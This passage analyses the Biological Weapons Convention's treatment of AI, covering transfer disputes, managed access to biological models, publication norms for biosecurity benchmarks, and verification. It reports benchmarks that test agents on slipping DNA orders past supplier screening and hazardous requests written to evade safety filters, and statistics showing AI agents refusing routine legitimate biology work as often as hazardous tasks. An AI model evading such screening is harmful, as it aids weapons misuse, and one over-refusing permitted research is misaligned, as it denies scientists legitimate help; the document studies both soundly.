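The Working Group set up in 2022 to strengthen the Convention is trying to agree on language about this dispute. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) included an international laboratory network to promote the "fullest possible exchange" in its list of measures under Article X, but the list had no paragraph on restricting transfers. India and Norway later led consultations on such a paragraph. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegations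 agreed to the paragraph's opening on 21 August 2026, after the text was reworded to recall earlier Review Conferences.

According to a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the paragraph opens by recalling the understanding on "restrictions and/or limitations on transfers of scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials" inconsistent with the Convention's objectives and provisions. Delegations also accepted a first sub-paragraph, which urges states to avoid hampering economic or technological development and peaceful cooperation in biology. Article X already requires this in stronger language. The opening also changes little, since any government can maintain that its own restrictions are consistent with the Convention.

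The second sub-paragraph, which would call on states to bring their national rules on "international exchanges and transfers" into line with the Convention, remained unresolved. Iran, Cuba, Belarus and China wanted it to name Article X, because the section is about that article. The United States objected that naming Article X without Articles III or VII (on helping states exposed to danger by a breach) would unbalance the text, and France, Germany and Japan also preferred a general reference. Mali did too, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. South Korea was willing to consider naming Article X but opposed a separate reference to export control systems.

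The United States then offered to accept the mention of Article X if another sub-paragraph encouraged states to provide assistance under Article X for implementing the whole Convention, including Article III. Cuba said this would open a "Pandora's box", and China denied that the two articles were directly related. China's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2011 understanding, which mentions Article X in a paragraph about Article III. Iran proposed restating that paragraph. The 2011 document also urges states to make their transfer rules consistent with "all the articles of the Convention", wording that could serve as a compromise on the disputed phrase.

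Delegations had also not agreed on a related text about an advisory group for cooperation. At the closing meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States wanted the text to say that the group "may" report on strengthening cooperation, while Iran wanted "will". Cuba asked to replace "challenges" with "obstacles", or to use both words. If the group reported regularly on obstacles, a government whose scientists could not use a foreign AI model would have somewhere to raise the matter, though nobody would have to grant them access.

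Everything agreed in August is provisional. Delegations accept individual passages on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole report, and they can abandon their earlier positions if they do not (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Even if adopted, the report would only make recommendations for the Tenth Review Conference to consider.

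### When a company restricts a dataset or model

Article X binds states, but companies control much of the AI technology that other countries want. UNODA listed speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at a side event for States Parties in August 2026. Companies can brief States Parties at such events without taking on any of the states' duties.

Suppose a company collects thousands of viral sequences, trains a model on them and keeps the dataset private. The company cannot breach Article X, which binds only states, but its home government might have failed to "facilitate" exchange. Another government that wanted the data could argue that its right to take part means little if private owners hold everything worth exchanging. But the article lets each state choose how to facilitate exchange, and nothing in it clearly requires a state to seize or publish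 private property. The 2011 document recognises the private sector's "important role" in transferring technology but does not create a duty to share. A government could instead meet its obligation by, for example, funding public databases or joint research.

A company that chooses to limit a biological model to vetted users, a form of managed access, raises no issue under Article X, but a state that requires the vetting by law has to justify it. Such a law is easy to defend if officials ask applicants what they intend to do and how they will protect the model, and if researchers from every State Party can apply. It is harder to defend if only domestic universities can realistically pass, or if foreign applications go unanswered for years.

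Barring users by country creates the most serious conflict with Article X when the state requires it. A company that leaves a market because of cost or legal risk has made a private decision, but if sanctions law forbids it to serve users there, the government has restricted the exchange. If a company refuses users after an informal request from an official, the refusal is the state's act only if the state instructed or controlled it.

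Nationality is a poor guide to how a laboratory will use a model. A country-wide bar treats a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory alike, which conflicts with the 2011 call for cooperation without discrimination. The government imposing the bar could reply that it cannot check how anyone in that country will use the model, or that the country's authorities run a weapons programme and could demand access from any laboratory. This reply would be strong if there were credible evidence of such a programme. Without that evidence, the government should at least be willing to consider individual exceptions.

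Article III's ban on transfers probably does not cover information, so the article gives a government less support for restricting a digital file than for refusing to export a toxin. To restrict a model, the government has to rely on the article's ban on assistance, the agreed call for export controls or Security Council Resolution 1540. These can all justify restrictions, but they focus on the likely recipient and use, so a general fear of sharing advanced AI is not enough.

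### Whether "fullest possible" allows for security limits

One defence of these restrictions relies on the words "fullest possible". On this argument, if a state cannot share a model without a serious risk that someone will use it to make a weapon, sharing it is not "possible" in the sense of Article X. The preamble supports this reading, since its aim is to exclude biological weapons completely. So does the 2011 declaration that the Convention forms a "composite whole", since an interpreter should not read one article in a way that defeats another.

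The objection is that "possible" ordinarily means feasible, and sending a file is nearly always feasible, even when it is unwise. If "possible" meant whatever the exporting government considered safe, that government could reduce its obligation to almost nothing, and "fullest" would have no effect.

Article X allows security limits on the exchange of knowledge. The duty covers exchange only "for peaceful purposes", and the article's second paragraph ends with the phrase "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", which include Article III. These terms are narrower than a general power to protect national security. They support a restriction meant to prevent someone from acquiring biological weapons, but not one meant to preserve a commercial lead or slow a rival's AI industry.

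On this reading, the words "fullest possible" still affect how a state shares something risky. If it can safely give vetted researchers access to a model, or publish aggregate results without the dangerous details, then that much exchange is possible and a complete refusal is harder to defend. Managed access is therefore often the best way to comply with Article X, although importing countries have reason to ask who does the vetting and whether they can challenge the decisions.

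### What the example team holds back

Suppose the university team publishes its paper, the written questions and the transcripts of the laboratory trial, but withholds the model's answers about dangerous pathogens and gives only vetted researchers access to the fine-tuned weights. Article X does not prevent any of this, because these are the university's choices and not the state's.

If the government AI institute ordered the team to withhold the answers, the state would have to defend the decision, but it could do so fairly easily. The answers might help someone make a weapon, and scientists elsewhere can still learn from the published results how much the model helped novices. The case for withholding an answer containing only harmless textbook biology would be weaker.

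The weights need more thought because they could be useful for ordinary research. If the institute allowed access only to researchers in countries that belong to the Australia Group, it would exclude the team's own co-author in Brazil, which is not a member. The institute would be refusing a scientist it knows to have a peaceful purpose, and the Brazilian government could fairly cite the 2011 understanding in objecting. Reviewing each applicant's project and security instead would protect the weights about as well and be much easier to reconcile with Article X.

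## How AI biosecurity results are published and what is withheld

The Biological Weapons Convention has no rule on what researchers may publish. The States Parties recommend publishing biological research, and export law can require a licence for particular passages, but neither determines whether a team should release its test questions or a fine-tuned model. Researchers, companies, journals and funders decide that case by case.

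Researchers have four main options: publish everything, including questions, data, code and model weights; publish the results but withhold the materials; publish the results and share the materials only with vetted users, which is called managed access; or publish nothing. A single study often combines several of these, because releasing its transcripts may be dangerous even if the paper is harmless.

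Researchers usually withhold material because they fear an information hazard. RAND uses that term in a working paper for findings that have scientific value but could also help someone cause significant harm.

Biological design tools are often fully open-source. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and closely examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it, which suggests that developers have seldom based release decisions on risk.

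### Results without all the materials

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, refuse dangerous biology requests and accept legitimate ones. Its 107 tests comprise 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

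The researchers released two of the 107 tests, one of each kind, and restricted access to the rest. They call this "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice", which appeals to custom without identifying a particular danger. The danger is clear for the hazardous tests, each of which is a harmful request written to get past a safety filter, but less clear for the routine tests, which come from papers anyone can read. A better reason for keeping the routine tests private might be that developers could train models on public questions, making the scores nearly meaningless.

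Restricting access makes the main finding hard to check. That finding depends on how 14 experts wrote and classified the tasks, and readers cannot judge the classification from two examples. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal test has no single correct answer, so other experts might have classified some tasks differently.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) withheld much less in *ABC-Bench*. Their benchmark has three tasks for AI agents: designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. All eight models they tested beat the median human expert on every task the models answered. On fragment design, the models' average scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, while the experts averaged 0.33. But only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task. They also had to write code for work they would often do with design software, so the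 comparison probably understates what experts can do.

Liu and colleagues omitted one prompt, for the task on DNA orders. They had worded it to hide the task's purpose, so a reader could have used it as a template for fooling a model. In a statement on the paper's wider impact, they accept that publishing such tests can draw attention to a dangerous capability. They give three reasons for publishing anyway: they left out the prompt, the tasks cover capabilities already documented in public literature, and developers need tests like these before they release models.

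Liu and colleagues' appeal to public literature does not fit the task on DNA orders, which they say elsewhere in the paper has no published protocol. The omission of the prompt therefore matters more than their statement implies. Developers do benefit from the benchmark, since major AI companies have already used it. People outside the research team have therefore run the tasks, including the one that the public cannot see.

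### Managed access to data and code

Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes how researchers at Microsoft and several partner organisations began studying in late 2023 how well DNA suppliers' screening copes with AI-designed proteins. Their data and code could have shown an attacker where the screening was weak, so they delayed public disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted fixes, a practice they took from cybersecurity.

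The researchers also asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to release. Some urged full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while some wanted restraint.

*Science* published the paper in October 2025. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which holds them in tiers by potential hazard. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The material can be declassified when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft's researchers provided an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently.

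Microsoft Research believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. In the H5N1 dispute, flu experts thought redaction was unworkable. A permanent body that vets applicants makes redaction more practical, although sending controlled technology abroad can still require an export licence. The non-disclosure terms can also make errors harder to correct, because someone who repeats the study and finds one may be unable to publish the evidence.

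Other organisations want to use managed access more widely. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of tools that help vaccine developers understand an emerging virus but could also help someone design a harmful variant. NTI wants developers to limit such tools to validated users. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans increasingly strict checks for people who want to use the riskier capabilities of its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. CEPI also reports growing interest in managed access for publications that contain dual-use information.

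*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for vetting users instead of filtering content because people can get around keyword filters. The BioSecBench results support this. Models that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones, probably because their filters reacted to words such as "pathogen" and missed hazards in the attached files. But vetting does little to stop an approved insider.

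### A model released without some of its training data

The developers of Evo 2 released their genome model openly but left human-infecting viruses out of its training data to limit its ability to model them. Further training can partly restore that ability, so this method works best when the missing data are hard to find.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments, funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that pose particular AI-related risks. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions.

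*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how that proposal might have worked in the pandemic. Early studies of how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies could have fallen into a restricted tier, although vaccine scientists needed that information. Any access system would therefore need a fast procedure for emergencies.

### What STREAM asks evaluators to disclose

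Readers of an AI company's safety report often can't tell how its tests worked. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each.

Under STREAM, evaluators explain which threat a test concerns and what score would suggest the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. They give the number of questions and at least one example with an answer, and describe how they graded the responses. They identify the exact model version, any safeguards active during the test, and the people whose scores they used for comparison. When they interpret the results, they report what evidence would have changed their conclusion, any notable disagreements, and how much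 time they had before the model's release.

STREAM lets companies withhold hazardous details. Evaluators can redact most of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. They can also give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report without losing credit. A company that cited BioSecBench could therefore publish one redacted test and ask an outside body to examine the others.

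Outside review of this kind is a good compromise, but its value depends on the reviewer's independence and on how much the published statement reveals. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a poor test can earn a high score if the company describes it fully. Its first version covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks, and gives only preliminary guidance for uplift studies.

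### What laws and company frameworks add

STREAM is voluntary, but some laws require companies to publish their conclusions about risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Companies may redact material to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

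Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send a full model report to the European Commission's AI Office, but publish a summary only where the public needs one to help assess or reduce a systemic risk. They can remove sensitive details from the summary.

Companies have also made their own commitments. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to release "key information" about its evaluations without the sensitive details. They also find that companies' model reports often omit basic information about methods.

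A company can therefore meet its duty to publish a risk assessment without giving readers enough information to judge the evidence behind it. Following STREAM could partly fix this, because many of its criteria can be met in a few sentences that reveal nothing dangerous. Neither the California law nor the EU code would normally apply to a university team that tests another developer's model.

### Codes of conduct and journal review

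Scientists at Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021. The topics of the ten principles include research management, training and the dissemination of findings. Under the dissemination principle, scientists should balance the benefits of sharing results against the harm that misuse could cause. Universities and academies can adopt the guidelines without endorsement by the States Parties.

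The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, published in 2022, addresses a wider audience of governments, funders, research institutions, publishers and scientists. It encourages them to consider risks from the planning of a project through to publication. Starting early matters in AI research because a team that first thinks about misuse when the paper is ready may already have put transcripts in a shared folder. Neither document is binding, and neither specifies which test questions or model weights a team should withhold.

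Journals can enforce their own decisions about publication. In 2003 a group of leading editors agreed that they might ask authors to modify a paper, or decline to publish it, if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. Editors at some journals, including *Nature*, also consult biosecurity experts about difficult manuscripts.

Much AI research reaches readers before any journal editor has seen it. At a workshop held by the US National Academies, the computational biologist Anthony Gitter contrasted journals, which screen manuscripts, with the more open system in which researchers share models and data directly. At the same workshop, the biosecurity specialist James Diggans called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard. Without such norms, one team can publish material similar to what another withholds, and both can say they followed good practice.

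### American policy since May 2025

American researchers expected a new federal policy on dangerous biological research to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an executive order the day before that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Reason (2025) reports that the office missed that deadline, frustrating critics who wanted tighter limits.

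The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work, such as making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, whose results could have serious consequences for society. Research that might produce such results needs an independent review before it can receive federal money.

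Purely computational research is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". That term covers research in countries on a government list and research outside the United States by listed institutions or individuals. The exemption includes building models and using them to design novel biological agents, but it doesn't apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design in the laboratory.

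This line between digital designs and physical organisms resembles the better reading of Article I, but the American policy also depends on where researchers work and who they are. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

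The policy contains little on publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took, any information safeguards their funder required, and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous work, but need not adopt them. If a project needs independent review, its funder can require early disclosure to a journal or limits on information sharing as a condition of the grant. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, a phrase the policy does not define.

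The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the existing suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research will end only when the guidance and the independent review body are in place. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, potentially dangerous projects remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. A laboratory planning such work cannot rely on the July text alone, but the rules are fairly clear for a team doing only computer-based tests, as long as no listed entity is involved.

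### Checking results when release is permanent

One argument against withholding details is that it can hide errors and self-interested reporting. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to report reassuring results, while one that favours restrictions on its rivals may prefer alarming ones. Outsiders who see only a score cannot detect either bias. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with cases in other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions data and the drug company Merck's concealment of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx. Withholding can also leave defenders unaware of a weakness they could fix.

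The argument for withholding results is that publication is permanent. A team can release a transcript later if it proves harmless, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. Even an incomplete answer may become more useful when better models can fill the gaps. Liu and colleagues stress that this problem is especially serious for open model weights.

That asymmetry justifies caution about model weights, detailed answers and data that could help someone produce a pathogen. It does little to justify withholding sample sizes, error rates or the identity of the model, which are essential for judging a study and provide almost no help with a weapon. Delay also does permanent harm if a government bases policy on a mistaken result before anyone can check it.

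Independent review is the best way to check the most sensitive material, because a few qualified people can examine the evidence without making it public. It works less well for surprising results, because scientists usually become confident in a finding after many groups have tried to reproduce it, and a small panel cannot replace that. A team that expects its result to influence policy should therefore let several groups repeat the test under controlled access.

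### What a record of release decisions can prove

A team that withholds material should record what it considered releasing, who reviewed it, what they decided and why. A record made before publication is good evidence that the team took misuse seriously. It can also support a claim of peaceful purpose, especially if it shows that the team released everything needed to address the scientific question and withheld only what could help an attacker.

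The record of what was published and withheld cannot by itself prove that research has a peaceful purpose. A weapons programme would also restrict access to its data and could give equally sensible reasons. Publishing a harmless study does not prove peaceful purpose either, because the laboratory could be hiding related work. Reviewers who have seen the withheld files can confirm what those files contain, but not that no others exist.

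A record can also count against the people who wrote it. If a government institute noted that a particular foreign weapons programme needed a result and published it anyway, the note would help to show the knowledge required for assistance under Article III. Teams should still keep records, but they should resolve any serious warning they have recorded before they publish.

### A release plan for the example project

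The university team should agree on its release plan before collecting data, and ask a biosecurity specialist outside the team to review it. The export checks still apply to each item. If the team had US federal funding, the 2026 policy would allow the written test unless a listed entity took part. It would also allow the laboratory trial as long as nobody tried to make the harmless virus more dangerous.

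| Item | Who receives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Everyone | Methods and aggregate results do not explain how to make a weapon |
| Laboratory transcripts | Everyone, after removal of personal details and any dangerous digressions | They concern routine work with a harmless virus |
| Written questions | Everyone for a few representative examples; vetted researchers for the rest | The full set shows which problems experts think important, and developers could train models on it |
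| Model's answers to the written questions | Independent reviewers | Correct answers could help someone make a weapon |
| Scoring code | Everyone, without the answer key | Others can check the calculations |
| Fine-tuned weights | Vetted researchers, through a university server | The team could not recall downloaded copies |

In many countries the team could lawfully publish all its questions, so it must judge whether to withhold most of them based on the risk and the future value of the test. The paper should give the total number of questions, explain how the team chose the examples it published and tell other researchers how to apply for the rest. It should also follow STREAM by identifying the model versions, the active safeguards and the uncertainty in the scores.

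The government AI institute partly funded the study, so a reviewer with no stake in the result would be more convincing than the institute. That reviewer could regrade a random sample of the model's answers and publish a short statement on whether the team's scores were accurate.

Server access would let researchers query the fine-tuned model and measure its performance without downloading it. They could not freely examine or retrain it, so the team should consider supervised access for projects that require either. If independent tests showed that the model gave no more help with dangerous tasks than models already available for download, the case for restricting its weights would be weak.

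The team should review the restrictions a year after publication. By then, public sources may contain the withheld answers, and the team could release them. But better models may have made some withheld questions more sensitive, in which case the team should keep those restricted and explain why.

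## How doubts about compliance are raised and answered

A government that suspects another of breaching the Convention can ask it for an explanation, call a meeting of the States Parties or complain to the UN Security Council. If it believes that someone has used a biological weapon, it can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The Convention has no inspectors who can enter a laboratory and determine whether a breach has occurred.

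### Consultation, complaint and investigation

Article V sets no procedure for consultation, so governments usually raise doubts privately first. In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak.

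Review Conferences later added a formal consultative meeting, which any State Party can request. The States Parties have held two. At the first, in 1997, they discussed Cuba's allegation about the crop pest *Thrips palmi*. The United States replied that the pilot of its aircraft had released only smoke, to signal to another plane. The British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

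A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI should include all possible evidence. A decision to investigate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can therefore each block an investigation of themselves or an ally.

The Secretary-General's mechanism, which the UN General Assembly set up in 1987, avoids the Security Council veto. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to send experts to collect samples and interview witnesses. The best-known mission went to Syria in 2013 and confirmed the use of sarin, a chemical weapon. No Secretary-General has used the mechanism for an alleged biological attack. It covers only the alleged use of weapons, so it could not examine an AI study or a laboratory that nobody connects with an attack.

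### What the yearly declarations reveal

States Parties try to prevent suspicion by exchanging declarations, known as confidence-building measures, every April. About half take part in a typical year. Some publish their declarations while others share them only with governments, and nobody checks whether they are accurate.

The part on biodefence is the most useful for judging a research programme. A government states whether it has a national biological defence research programme and, if so, describes the programme's aims, its funding and the share of the work done by contractors. For each main facility, it gives the location, laboratory space, number of staff and funding sources, and the publication details discussed under Article X. A reader can learn that an army institute has grown or taken up a new field, but not what happened in a particular experiment.

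Whether a government-run AI evaluation belongs in the declaration depends mainly on who runs it and why. If a biodefence agency tests whether a language model could help an enemy make a weapon, the test is part of the national biodefence programme, even though it takes place on a computer. The agency should also count any test that it pays a company to run. But when a civilian AI institute tests commercial models for public safety, its work may have no connection with that programme.

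In the 1990s, the BWC Ad Hoc Group tried to negotiate a verification protocol. In one draft, it had not settled whether states would declare all "research and development activities" in a biodefence programme or only relevant "experimental" or "pilot" studies. The narrower wording might have left out a purely written test of an AI model.

A government has good reason to declare such tests anyway. The form covers aims and budgets, not results, so declaring the tests would reveal nothing dangerous. Omissions also look bad if they are discovered later, as when journalists revealed Clear Vision, a project to copy a Soviet bomblet that the United States had not declared. Listing a civilian safety test under biodefence could make it look military, but the government could avoid this by describing the test in a separate note and naming the civilian body responsible.

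### Russia's complaints about laboratories in Ukraine

The dispute over Ukraine is an example of one government using another's open research as evidence against it. The United States had helped former Soviet republics secure dangerous pathogens since the 1990s, and from 2005 the Pentagon supported Ukrainian laboratories that monitored disease. The US and Ukrainian governments had both described this cooperation publicly.

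In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found documents showing that the laboratories were destroying pathogens to hide a weapons programme. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples so that fighting would not release them. Russia took its allegations to the Security Council that month. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told members that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

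Russia then used Article V, and at its request the States Parties held their second formal consultative meeting in August and September 2022. Russia cited studies of diseases carried by migratory birds and bats, shipments of samples abroad and an American patent for releasing mosquitoes from a drone. It also complained that the United States and Ukraine had left relevant work out of their yearly declarations. Both governments answered in writing and in person, and most of the governments that spoke rejected the allegations. Because the meeting worked by consensus, its final report could only record that the participants had not agreed.

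In October Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it; and the other ten members abstained. The dispute continued at the Review Conference that December.

Russia's evidence was weak by the standard of Article I. Birds carry pathogens across borders, which is an ordinary reason to study them, and a patent does not show that anyone has built the device. Russia did not identify an agent held in a type or quantity that disease monitoring could not explain. But the procedures include no step at which a neutral party assesses the evidence, so Russia could keep citing its complaint as unanswered while its opponents kept calling it disinformation.

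The episode also influenced what Russia wants from the declarations. According to CBW Events, Russia was still pressing in August 2026 for attention to its proposal that states declare military biological laboratories abroad. Such declarations could be useful whatever Russia's motives, because foreign-funded laboratories are easy to misrepresent when neither the funding government nor the host government has described them.

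### American compliance reports

The United States more often makes its accusations outside the Convention's procedures. Each year the State Department publishes a report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. In recent editions it concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, in breach of Article I. It expresses serious concerns about China and Iran but does not conclude that either has such a programme.

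These reports give the United States government's opinion and bind nobody else. The public versions contain little evidence, because much of it comes from intelligence, so outsiders cannot check most of the conclusions. The accused governments deny the allegations, and the United States has not taken any of them to the Security Council under Article VI.

American officials have also used open research to question China's compliance. One of their stated concerns is that scientists at Chinese military medical institutions gave presentations on identifying and testing potent toxins with both peaceful and military uses. These presentations are better grounds for a question than a study of migratory birds, since the institutions are military and a toxin can itself be a weapon. But they do not show a breach, because defensive programmes, including the American one, also study toxins.

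### How an accuser could use an AI threat study

An accuser can find plenty to quote in a published AI study. Suppose a government institute removes a model's safeguards, asks it about weapons pathogens and reports that the model's answers were better than an expert's. Anyone who read the full paper would see that it was a safety evaluation. But a hostile government could truthfully state that its rival had built an unrestricted model and used it to produce expert advice on biological weapons, omitting only the purpose, which matters most under Article I.

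A secret study avoids this problem until somebody leaks it. Then the accuser can add that the government hid the work and left it out of its declarations. The government has to prove a peaceful purpose with documents that nobody outside it has seen, and it may be unable to release the most convincing ones because they describe the dangerous answers.

Publication is usually the safer choice, even though it gives critics more material. In the Ukrainian case, other governments could compare Russia's account with what the laboratories had said for years about their work. An AI institute can make the same comparison possible by publishing its aims and methods before a test and its aggregate results afterwards.

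NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, argues that perception rather than capability may drive the risks from AI and biological weapons. If that is right, a misleading account of a safety test could do harm even if the model was of little use to an attacker. A government that believed its rival had gained an advantage might start its own offensive work and call it defence.

### The first attempts at verification

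In 1991 the States Parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to find out whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, comparing declarations and examining satellite images. Others required inspectors to visit and interview staff, check equipment, audit records or take samples.

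The experts concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations would be useful. Monitoring publications, for example, might reveal a laboratory missing from a country's declaration, and a visit could then show what the laboratory did. They could not get around the fact that the same microbes and fermenters serve peaceful and hostile purposes, so even a thorough inspection might end with a judgment about intent.

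By 2001 the chairman of the protocol negotiations, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a text of about 200 pages that combined compulsory declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches, all run by a new organisation. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. Supporters, who had never promised certain detection, thought that the risk of being caught would deter some states and that honest states would gain a way to clear their names.

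### The American proposal for AI-based verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, welcomed the initiative and said that Russia was willing to take part, but there was not yet a design for Russia to accept or reject.

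AI could help the Convention's secretariat, which has a staff of four, read declarations that arrive in several languages and formats. A language model could translate them, compare each with the previous year's and list the gaps. It could also search scientific papers, patents, job advertisements, company registers and purchasing records for facilities that a government had not declared. Other models could look for new construction in satellite images. VEREX considered these remote measures, but AI could carry them out faster than anyone could have in 1993.

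False alarms would be a serious problem because real violations are rare. Suppose a system screens 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are doing prohibited work. If it correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one per cent of the rest, it will still produce about 100 false alarms, and roughly eleven of every twelve flagged laboratories will be innocent. Such a list could help investigators decide where to look first, but treating a flag as a finding of non-compliance would be reckless.

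A state could also deceive the system by publishing plausible vaccine papers from a weapons laboratory, or by keeping the laboratory's name out of every public record. Open sources contain the most information about countries whose scientists publish freely, so a system that relies on them could raise more questions about an open biodefence programme than about a secret weapons programme. The same bias would affect AI research, since a university that released its test questions would be far easier to find than a ministry that ran the same test in private.

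Governments that distrust the United States would hardly accept a compliance assessment from a model that an American company had trained and that they could not examine. Access to the model would not fully solve this, because engineers often cannot explain why a large model gave a particular answer. Under the BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025, verification methods should provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance". A list of public documents with each discrepancy marked might meet that standard, but a score without checkable reasons does not.

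A modest version of the proposal is therefore more promising than an automated system that judges compliance. Every State Party could use the same open tool to find discrepancies, and human experts from several regions would check them before anyone asked a government for an explanation. The October 2025 draft encourages states to run trials of verification measures with industry and report the findings. In such a trial, organisers could hide known errors in mock declarations and count how many the system caught and how many it reported where none existed.

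Some critics doubt that governments will reach any useful agreement in this area. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses proposals for an international deal on AI-made biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis is objecting to limits on AI, which would be harder to police than a shared tool for reading declarations. But the tool would also need political consent, which has been hard to get in the Geneva negotiations.

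### The Working Group's draft on compliance

In its draft, the Working Group created in 2022 leaves the development of a verification system to a new body, an open-ended working group on compliance and verification, which the Tenth Review Conference would set up. Under the October 2025 version, that group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote methods, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and a possible new organisation. It would also consider scientific developments that could make new measures possible. An AI system would fit in this category, although the section on compliance does not mention AI.

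The new group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. In August 2026 the Working Group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned delegations about this timetable and suggested finding parts of the package that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately.

*The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by February 2026 there was consensus on creating the new group but not on what it should verify. The United States wanted it to focus on Article I and on Article II, which requires states to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations objected. Some also wanted to verify cooperation under Article X, while others pointed out that further articles contain prohibitions too. Article III is one of them, so this disagreement affects whether the group could ever examine a transfer or an act of assistance.

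Delegations also disagreed about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some argued that verification must be binding to work, and others that voluntary measures could reinforce a binding core. The United States raised questions about the phrase again in August. India suggested requiring any verification arrangements to apply to all States Parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". An AI system that read English-language research better than research in other languages would have trouble meeting that condition.

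On 21 August the Netherlands presented a compromise on some of the topics for the new group. According to a United Nations transcript, the compromise text has three paragraphs that follow the structure of Article I, covering prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch delegate said the text was deliberately general to avoid prescribing what experts should discuss. The meeting accepted the text without objection.

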